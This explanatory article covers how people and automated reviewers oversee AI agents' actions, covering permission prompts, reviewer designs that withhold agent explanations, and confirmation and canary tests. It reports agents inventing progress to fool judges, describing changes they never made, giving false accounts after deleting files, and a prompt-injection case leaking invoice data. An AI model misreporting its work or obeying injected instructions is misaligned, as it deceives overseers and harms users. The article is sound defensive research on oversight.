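An ordinary justification misled the judges as much as a deliberate attempt to persuade them. The judges became more willing to accept any answer, much as people who search for rare targets become less willing to report one. On average, they did not become clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because they also accepted more correct answers, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change.

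The content of the explanations influenced the judges, since generic text that did not support the particular answer made them slightly stricter. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation. Asking the judges to be cautious, or to solve the problem themselves first, gave limited protection that varied between models.

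These judges were assessing answers about images, while *Gaming the Judge* examines how judges assess agents' actions. Its researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning in 800 records of website use, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one record, the user wanted a hot spring package starting on 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. The original reasoning named 30 March as the date to select, and the judge noticed the error. When the rewritten reasoning stated that the site had confirmed the correct date, the same judge marked the task as a success.

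Invented progress of this kind was the most effective change. For two of the judges, it added 20 to 30 percentage points to the share of failed tasks they passed, while more confident wording typically added five to ten. Invented progress also closely resembles the most common mismatch in the pull requests, where agents described changes they had not made. So a model may produce the most misleading kind of text by mistake.

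A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning helped only partly. For GPT-4o, it reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18. The judges in this experiment were older models, and they assessed finished tasks instead of deciding whether to allow the next step. Still, many of them believed the text even though they had screenshots that contradicted it.

### Keeping the agent's prose from the reviewer

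If warnings are not enough, a developer can remove the explanation before the reviewer sees it. The automated reviewer in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's messages, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and the tool results.

One aim is to prevent the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that calls an action safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar appeal works on model judges. When persuasive phrases were added to wrong math solutions, references to the judge's own past decisions raised scores the most. Larger models were not much harder to sway.

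Removing tool results also protects the reviewer from prompt injection. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the reviewer never reads the file. The reviewer sees only the user's request and the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which is enough to block the action.

Anthropic tried other combinations before it settled on this one. When the reviewer also saw the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see their requests. The evidence for the final choice is fairly thin. Anthropic published no figures for the alternatives, and its set of real cases contained only 52 actions. It also added the agent's messages and the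 tool results together, so the test does not show how much the messages alone impaired the reviewer.

The design also has drawbacks. The reviewer cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer does not know whether the agent found the job in a search or made up its number. The reviewer also misses anything revealing that the agent writes. If an agent proposes a harmless-looking command while its reasoning describes a harmful plan, a reviewer that sees the command but not the reasoning would probably allow it. Anthropic therefore regards its reviewer as a complement to separate monitoring of the agent's reasoning. The reviewer can also misread the user's words, for instance by treating a vague request as consent to a drastic step.

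### Should people see the action first?

A permission prompt could apply a milder version of this idea to people by showing the command before the agent's explanation. The reviewer would then form an opinion before reading an argument for approval, which should reduce anchoring.

Showing reviewers an agent's action before its explanation would probably not be enough to keep the explanation from misleading them. Participants in Danry and colleagues' study rated every headline before they saw the AI system's label, and deceptive explanations still changed their minds. A first impression gives limited protection if the reviewer has no facts to support it. None of these experiments varied the order in which people saw an agent's action and its explanation, so the benefit of showing the action first is a reasonable guess.

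Removing explanations altogether would hinder human reviewers more than automated ones. An automated reviewer can usually work out what a shell command does, but many users cannot. Staff who review agents for an organisation also need to know why the agent chose its target and what it has already tried.

Explanations can also expose mistakes. In the hotel booking, the agent gave one date in its original reasoning and clicked on another, which made the error easier to see. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A reviewer who saw only the job's number might have approved the deletion, but an explanation that the agent had picked the closest name would have shown that it was guessing.

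But this depends on the reviewer reading the explanation to find errors, not for reassurance, and in Microsoft's studies of agents, a reasonable-looking process reassured people about wrong answers. Reading critically is easier when the explanation contains something to check. A developer has to take "safe to delete" on trust, but can compare "merged into the main branch on 3 March" with the repository's history before approving the deletion.

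## What should a permission prompt show?

A permission prompt should show what an action will do, in terms that the reviewer can compare with the original request. Coding agents usually show the command instead, and even a harmful command can look routine. In the most direct experiment so far, people stopped more harmful actions when the prompt also included exact details, the user's instructions and the relevant history. But fuller prompts took longer to read, and even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

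### When the command hides the effect

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI agents mishandling files from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with its permission prompts turned off.) Most came from GitHub. In 158 of the reports, the agent had done real harm, such as erasing someone's home directory. The others demonstrated a possible attack or described a weakness.

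User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some reports had both problems. A clearer prompt would directly help only with the 31, although the researchers argue that uninformative prompts are also one reason people stop reading prompts or turn them off.

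One of the 31 involved the command "python3 setup.py", which runs a script that developers often use to install software. Approving the command authorises whatever code the script contains. Even a Python expert can't tell from the command alone whether the script will install a library or send the user's passwords to a stranger. The same problem made "npm run analyze" the most frequently missed threat in the browser game.

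Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In another example, a user asks Codex to replace "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The prompt displays a script that checks whether the file exists, edits it, and then searches it for both words. One line could describe the effect, but the user has to work it out from the code. The prompt also includes an option to allow the editing command without asking again, and that command could rewrite many other files.

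One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats an unquoted "~" as shorthand for that directory. A user who knew that the agent was trying to remove a stray file could easily have approved the command. The mistake would have been much easier to see in a prompt that showed the directory's full path.

Agents often can't supply the missing information themselves. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account of events in 11%.

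These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because people are more likely to post about a lost hard drive than a minor mistake. If someone approved an uninformative prompt and no harm followed, the case would not appear in the reports. The researchers also used an agent to label most of the reports, though they labelled 100 by hand first and reviewed the agent's output.

### What developers look for

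Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners about how they decide whether to grant permission, basing the survey on common answers from 18 interviews they held between June and August 2026. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permission requests. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong opinions about agents.

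Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). Nearly everyone was more willing to allow an action that only reads data, and 81.3% were more willing to allow an action with a clearly limited scope. About two thirds were less willing to allow an action that didn't fit the task.

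People decide whether to approve an action partly by asking what it will change, how far the change will reach and whether it is part of the task. If a prompt shows only the raw command, they have to work out all three themselves. Interviewees also cared about whether they could reverse a mistake, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how users can undo an action.

Knowing what a permission allows isn't enough to judge whether the agent is doing what the user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others, which the permission allowed but the user hadn't requested. Another interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

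These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and people may read less carefully than they say. The features they ask for may also not help them find mistakes.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to present an agent's trace. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some knowledge of agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. Participants mostly judged whether an answer was right, not whether to allow an action, but a reviewer of permission prompts also has to find one wrong detail among many correct ones.

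The first study used the ordinary trace, which listed the agent's plan and actions beside screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once, asking the agent to put a pizza in an online cart, list a website's tuna appetiser recipes, and calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong.

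In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's steps as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The specification display was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the assumptions behind it, such as the family not wanting guest passes. Eight of the 12 participants had also been in the first study.

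| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification display had the best results but took longest. The first column corresponds to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display also came with different questions, so the specification's errors may have been easier to find.

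Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but omits the details that contain the mistake. But some participants found the specification confusing because it lacked that sequence, and they consulted the full trace more often when using the specification.

The final design therefore combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a symbol showing whether the answer met it, contradicted it or left it unknown, and a link to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new design. Half of the answers were wrong.

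| Measure | Ordinary trace | New design | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy across all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* again gives each difference in standard deviations. Times for finding an error had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so saving 41 seconds is about two thirds of a standard deviation. The correction for small samples reduces this to 0.65, and the minus sign means people took less time. The researchers treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

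With only 12 people, the estimates are very uncertain, whatever the size of *g*. The interval for time includes zero, so the new design may not be faster. For accuracy, the results are compatible with anything from a medium decline to a large improvement. The estimated effect on confidence is large, but the true effect could be close to zero.

In this small sample, the new design made participants faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more errors. Judging from the published averages, they rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 13 of 24 with the new design. Accuracy improved only because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new design.

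Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have given participants false confidence. They had prepared the checklists by hand, and ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. A neat summary of an agent's account can therefore make the agent's mistakes more convincing. Participants could also check answers online, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

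### An experiment on the prompt itself

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested approval screens. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

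Twenty volunteers used each of the four screens, and half of each person's 12 decisions were about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Acceptable requests denied | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier events | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
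| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen only connected facts already shown, by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. After adjustment for other factors, this lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

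The experiment can't separate the effects of the user's instructions and the log, because both first appeared on the third screen. People also spent at least twice as long on the two fuller screens as on the short description, and the extra attention may explain some of the benefit. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to keep reading. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short description.

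Better prompt content also can't help someone who doesn't read it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was visible on the screen.

### What belongs in the prompt

The first line of a permission prompt should state the action's concrete effect in plain words, because the reviewer is deciding whether to allow that effect. Yan gave users four categories that work across tools: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan's prompts described each action without recommending approval. The prompt should still make the exact command available, since an expert may notice something the description leaves out.

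The prompt should also list the actual target files or recipients, not a pattern or a nickname. An otherwise correct action can destroy someone's work if it runs on the wrong folder, or leak a secret if it sends a message to the wrong person. If the agent is about to send a message, the reviewer also needs to see the text. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly everyone was dissatisfied with an email task because the agent sent the email without showing it first.

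The amount or the data involved can make an otherwise acceptable action harmful. A user who agreed to buy one ticket may not want ten, and a file named report.csv is safe to send only if it contains summary totals. The prompt should show the full price, the number of items or the kind of data, and the data's source if that affects the decision.

How much harm a mistake would do depends on whether the user can undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A sent email fails the third condition even if the sender can delete it from the server. A follow-up message might limit the harm but wouldn't undo the disclosure.

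An undo command can also do damage. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, someone else added useful work, and the system then restored a copy saved before the agent's edit. The restore reversed the edit but also erased the later work. A "reversible" label would hide this risk. A prompt is more useful if it names the recovery method, who can use it and what it wouldn't bring back. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a similar idea, a rollback screen that marks the effects it cannot reverse.

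The permission prompt should show the user's request in its original words. The agent's paraphrase may contain the misunderstanding that led to the action, and reviewers other than the user may never have seen the request. Automated checks need it too. Monitoring software built by the researchers behind the four approval screens recognised 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 30 when they stopped it from comparing actions with the user's instructions.

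A permission prompt should show the agent's important assumptions beside the request, so the user can see how the agent filled the gaps. Several participants in the Microsoft studies praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. Agents don't always disclose this information before they act. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests where a second record also matched. In one set of runs, the action was an irreversible cancellation. In 63% of the cases where the model Qwen3.5-27B acted, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

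Finally, the prompt should list important facts that nobody has checked. Otherwise, a reviewer may take the lack of a warning to mean that everything is fine. One participant in the second Microsoft study preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other displays suggested unjustified confidence.

Showing all seven elements on every prompt would create the overload they are meant to prevent. A routine test run may need only one line. For a serious action, the prompt should start with the facts most likely to change the decision and link to the supporting evidence. Those facts must be visible without a click, because many reviewers won't open the link.

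### Who supplies the facts?

If an agent describes its action incorrectly, a prompt that relies on that description will repeat the mistake. Software can get many of the facts without the model. It can expand a pattern into a list of files, read the price from the payment request, or query a server for the time a branch last changed.

The monitor in the invoice example records each tool call and its effects, and never uses the agent's account of them. In tests on 120 unsafe actions, it recognised 107 and returned "unknown" for another six. But it relies on complete records, and when some were missing, it recognised only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. A confident summary based on incomplete records could mislead a reviewer as badly as the agent's own description, so the prompt should show where records are missing.

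The descriptions that a tool's maker supplies are not fully independent either. Yan used a model to classify tools from their names, descriptions and expected inputs. On 100 tools, chosen to include difficult ones, it agreed with people about the main type of action 90% of the time. But the descriptions could be misleading, and the model didn't look at the details of individual calls, which matter because a file-management tool might list a folder in one call and delete it in the next.

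Reversibility labels also involve judgment. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own draft labels for 481 tools with labels derived from the tools' built-in safety hints, and 118 differed. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Much of the disagreement was about assumptions, such as who could carry out the recovery. The person reviewing a permission prompt needs to see those assumptions as well as the label.

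The agent's explanation can still help the reviewer understand what the agent is trying to do. The prompt should show it below the checked facts and label it, for example, "the agent's explanation, not checked", because a fluent explanation can make people more willing to accept a mistake.

### Rewriting the branch-deletion request

Suppose the agent that is cleaning up old branches proposes this command:

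`git for-each-ref --format='%(refname:lstrip=3)' 'refs/remotes/origin/2025-*' | xargs git push origin --delete`

The first half finds the shared branches whose names begin with "2025-", using the list stored on the developer's machine. The second half deletes them from the server. A developer who doesn't recognise every part might notice little more than the word "delete", which they expect in a clean-up.

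The table shows a rewritten prompt with invented details. "Tested" means an experiment has measured the effect of showing similar information, and "reasoned" means the case for including it rests on argument or on what users say they want.

| Element | Poor prompt | Better prompt | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | "Run this command?" | "Delete 14 branches from your team's server." | Tested, with uncertain benefit |
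| Target | The pattern "2025-*" | The server's name and a list of the 14 branches. "This will not delete branches on your own machine." | Tested as part of the exact details |
| Amount and data | Nothing | "The main branch contains all the work from 11 of these. The other 3 hold 27 changes that are not in it. Priya updated one of them yesterday." | Partly tested |
| Undo | Nothing | "You can recreate the 11 merged branches. No backup found for the other 3." | Reasoned |
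| Request | "Branch clean-up" | "You wrote: 'clean up old branches'." | Tested together with a log of events |
| Assumptions | Nothing | "The agent took 'old' to mean names starting with 2025, and included the shared server." | Tested only in traces, as part of a larger redesign |
| Not checked | Nothing | "Whether your colleagues still need the 3 unmerged branches or have their own copies." | Reasoned |
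| Agent's explanation | "These branches are stale and safe to delete." | "The agent's explanation: all 14 branches are merged. Our check found 3 that are not." | Reasoned |
| Choices | Allow, deny, don't ask again | Delete only the 11 merged branches, edit the list, ask a question, preview, allow all 14, deny | Reasoned |

The developer may realise from the first two lines alone that they meant the branches on their own machine. If they did mean the server's branches, the third line shows that deleting all 14 would destroy unfinished work. The software can establish both facts by fetching the server's current branches and comparing each with the main one. The agent has to supply its assumptions, because no independent check can show how it interpreted "old".

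The system should also replace the pattern in the command with the 14 branch names on the screen. Otherwise, if somebody creates another matching branch while the prompt is open, the command might delete a branch that the developer never saw. The system should ask again if the list or the state of those branches changes before the deletion runs.

Nobody has tested this complete prompt. The evidence is strongest for showing exact details and for showing the user's instructions together with the relevant history. It is weakest for the undo and "not checked" lines, although both address mistakes that agents and reviewers make. A useful next experiment would add these lines one at a time and make some of them false, to test whether reviewers notice when the prompt is wrong.

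### Choices beyond allow and deny

A reviewer may agree with an agent's aim but object to part of its action. If the only choices are "allow" and "deny", they have to accept the unwanted part or give up the useful part. In the first Microsoft study, four of the 12 participants said they wanted to offer an alternative when the agent asked for approval.

Editing a proposed action works well when the reviewer understands its content, such as the wording of an email or the amount of a payment. It works less well for a shell command the reviewer couldn't have written, because they may introduce a new mistake. After any edit, the system should work out the effects again and update the prompt before the action runs.

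Reviewers can also narrow an action's scope without knowing how to write the command. The developer could untick the three unmerged branches, or restrict the agent to their own machine. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer control over permissions or resources. Time limits matter too. When Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder after granting it, and old sessions kept that access if the user returned to them. If an option grants lasting permission, the prompt should therefore show how long the permission lasts and how to withdraw it.

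Asking a question lets the reviewer get missing information before deciding. The developer might ask, "Who last changed these three branches?" The system should answer from the server's records where it can. If the reviewer asks only "Is this safe?", the agent may produce another reassuring explanation.

The prompt should also let reviewers say what they object to when they deny a request. One practitioner refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a fault, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. An instruction such as "Don't delete anything on the server" would have set a clearer limit than denying one command, if the software enforced it.

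A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends simulating a plan and showing the user the predicted results before they approve or change it. Git, the program that manages the branches, has a dry-run option that would list the deletions without making them. The list would not show whether anyone still needed the work, so the developer would also need the other checks.

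Zhong and colleagues built a more realistic version for files. Their system, YoloFS, runs the agent's commands but keeps all file changes separate from the originals. The user can then review the changes and decide whether to keep them. The user would see what "python3 setup.py" did to their files, which the command alone doesn't show. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

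YoloFS can't hold back a payment, an email or a deletion on someone else's server. It also can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so it asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. The prompt names the file and the requested action, such as reading the user's private login key. The user can refuse without understanding the command that tried to open the file.

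## Which confirmation steps keep reviewers thinking?

A clear permission prompt doesn't help if the reviewer clicks "allow" without reading it. Some designs therefore add a step before approval, such as a short wait or a name to type. In experiments, people kept noticing the crucial detail after many repetitions when the step made them interact with it. Asking people to reflect on an AI system's advice has had weaker and less consistent effects. An organisation can also mix known bad actions into the queue to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

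### Waiting and typing

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested confirmation steps in *Your Attention Please* on 2,277 people who had signed up to review online games and did not know the study was about security. One game asked them to install a plug-in. Some saw "Microsoft" listed as its publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft", spelled with zeros.

One version of the installation window highlighted the publisher's name and disabled the install option for five seconds. Another made people retype the name. Both steps began only when someone moved the mouse to the install option, so refusing was always quick.

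| Installation window | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the real publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% |
| Highlight and five-second delay | 31% | 60% |
| Retype the publisher's name | 32% | 60% |

Both steps roughly halved the harmful installations and had little effect on the harmless ones. But of the 31 people who typed the fake name and installed the software, 23 could later pick that name from a list, which means they had taken it in and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. People who read a name because they have to type it may still misjudge the risk.

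In a second experiment, a game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. With an ordinary window, 51% of people granted access to every file, compared with 27% after a five-second delay and 7% when they had to type out the permission. The share who allowed the harmless cookie also fell, from 57% to 36% and 23%. Doubling the delay to ten seconds discouraged harmless approvals as much as harmful ones. These figures suggest that some people gave up, but they are rough because the groups that faced an extra step had fewer than 40 people each.

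The third experiment tested the effect of repetition. People repeatedly dismissed the same window for about two and a half minutes, and then its text changed to tell them to press "no". Only 14% of those with the ordinary window obeyed the first time, compared with 59% of those with the highlight and delay and 73% of those who had to type the text. A permanent high-contrast highlight had worked fairly well in the first experiment but achieved only 15% here, which suggests that a design that works once may fail in daily use.

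Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014) and added groups who saw few repetitions. With heavy repetition of the ordinary window, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third. Some of the extra steps also became less effective, but the two that forced people to interact with the changed text did not, which favours typing over a plain wait.

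Typing was also the slowest step. Even a five-second delay adds about eight minutes to a day with 100 prompts, so these steps make sense only for serious actions. What the reviewer types also matters. A developer who types the server's name before every deletion will soon do it automatically, because the name is the same for safe and unsafe deletions. Typing the number of branches with unmerged work would draw attention to information that should change the decision.

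Changing a prompt's appearance takes none of the reviewer's time, and it slowed habituation in the three-week phone experiment. But the students in that experiment installed only three apps a day, according to Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), while a developer might see every variation of a prompt in one morning. An attacker could also find it easier to fake a prompt whose appearance keeps changing.

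### Judging before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think at the moment they decide. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals.

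Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, give their own answer first, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table combines these three forcing designs and covers only the meals where the AI was wrong.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient to remove | 64% | 48% | not applicable |
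| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Made the best swap overall | 3% | 9% | 18% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people still did much better without the AI on meals where it was wrong. Across all meals, people made the best swap about as often with the forcing designs (33%) as without them (35%). The three designs did not clearly differ from one another, so there is no reason from this experiment to prefer judging first to waiting.

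Waiting might help because people use the time to think, or they might spend it looking at another window. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compares a group that gets the AI's help after engaging with the task with a group that gets it after a similar wait, whatever they do. This can distinguish the effect of engaging with the task from the effect of waiting alone. Researchers could test permission prompts the same way.

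People found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), though the difference in liking could be due to chance. The people who liked or trusted their version most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its confirmation prompts by user satisfaction could easily pick the less protective design.

A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate confirmation steps that require thought more than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems. A step that improves each decision could still reduce protection if it leads enough developers to turn off permission prompts.

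Judging first is also awkward to apply to an agent's actions, because a reviewer cannot assess a command before seeing it. They could write down beforehand what they would allow. A developer who had written "merged branches on my own machine" would quickly notice that a request to delete 14 branches from the team's server went beyond that. A misleading explanation could still change their mind, as in the headline study.

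### Asking the reviewer to explain or predict

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about a language model's work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, and another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth answered no such questions.

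People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who considered what might change accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only clear one in overreliance. Neither group did clearly better than people who were given no questions, although the paper's summary presents the assumptions exercise as a success. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, a further analysis found that those who identified assumptions were less likely to judge the plans correctly than those who were given no questions. The two analyses conflict, so the benefit is doubtful.

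In interviews with 12 other participants, the questions led some to read steps they had skipped or return to the source material. Participants in the main experiment rated the two exercises together as most helpful, although the combination did not clearly reduce overreliance.

Requiring a written answer can also fail to help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to manipulate them. Without a warning, people followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. But when people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate did not clearly differ from the rate with no warning. Writing may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, though the study did not test this. With 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small benefit.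 The paper cites another recent experiment, on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to counter biased AI advice.

Withholding part of an explanation to make people think harder can be less effective than giving them all of it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments with 264 and 210 people, who looked for shortest paths or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more.

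Asking the reviewer to state an action's expected effect may work better if software can check the answer. Before showing the list of branches, the system could ask, "How many branches do you expect this to delete, and from where?" If the developer answered "about five, on my machine", the system could show that the command would delete 14 from the server. Software can't check a free-text reason such as "looks fine" in this way. The experiments above did not test this version, and it would suit only actions whose effects software can work out in advance.

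### Planting known bad actions

Real weapons are rare in luggage, so airports test screeners with software that projects recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives onto images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require these tests and that airports also use them to identify screeners who detect too few threats. The tests may help maintain attention as well as measure it, since students who saw planted targets in the laboratory became better at finding rare real ones.

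Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for agents under the name "canaries". The software would occasionally display a harmful action in place of a real one and record the reviewer's answer. It would then disclose the test and show the real action for a decision. It must never run the planted action, and it must not pass the reviewer's refusal to the agent, because the agent never proposed that action.

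The number of tests determines how much the results can show. If *c* is the true catch rate and *n* is the number of tests, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) / n)

A reviewer who stops 40 of 50 planted actions has a measured catch rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be between 69% and 91%.

| Number of tests | Margin at a true rate of 80% | Time needed at one test per working day |
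|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 4 weeks |
| 50 | 11 points | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 8 points | 20 weeks |
| 250 | 5 points | About a year |

Measuring fatigue takes even more tests. With 25 tests early in a session and 25 late, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 65% could easily go unnoticed.

An organisation can get an estimate sooner by combining reviewers' results. Fifty reviewers who each take five tests in a week provide 250 answers. But answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the 250 answers are less informative than the table suggests. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the margin of error would be almost seven points instead of five. The combined rate also doesn't show which reviewers need help.

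More frequent tests would speed up the measurement, but they would also change how often reviewers see prompts that look dangerous. If one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the organisation adds one test per 100 prompts, reviewers see such prompts about 11 times as often as before. That may keep them alert, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue.

### When reviewers learn to spot the tests

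Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible combinations, which could make the tests less useful. A planted command could likewise stand out if it named a folder that the project didn't have or was unrelated to the agent's previous steps. Reviewers might also warn one another about tests they recognize.

If reviewers recognise some of the tests, the measured catch rate will be too high. Suppose reviewers stop 50% of real harmful actions but recognise 40% of the tests and always deny those. They would also stop half of the remaining tests, so the measured rate would be 70%. An organisation can check for this by comparing catch rates on new tests with those on tests it has used before. Tests based on real incidents, with names from the current project, should be harder to recognise.

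A reviewer who expects tests might also mistake a real attack for one. They would deny the command but not report the attack, and the agent could keep following the attacker's instructions. Telling reviewers about each test as soon as they answer reduces this risk, because a suspicious action that isn't followed by such a message must be real.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people have a reason to game it. If an employer punishes reviewers for missing tests, their safest response is to deny anything unusual. The employer should therefore track both their catch rate and how many acceptable actions they deny.

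### Shifts, rotation and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. Based on the screening studies, shorter shifts make the most sense for people who watch agents live or cannot control their workload.

Missed tests could also trigger a break, as the paper suggests, but one miss is weak evidence that a reviewer is tired. If a reviewer catches 80% of planted actions when alert and 40% when tired, and is tired 10% of the time, only a quarter of their misses would happen while they were tired. One miss may be enough reason to offer a ten-minute break, but not to send someone for retraining.

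Rotation can include periods when reviewers do the underlying work without AI, which should help them keep the skills they need to judge it. However, reviewers who have just rotated in have less context and may not know, for example, that a colleague is still using a branch.

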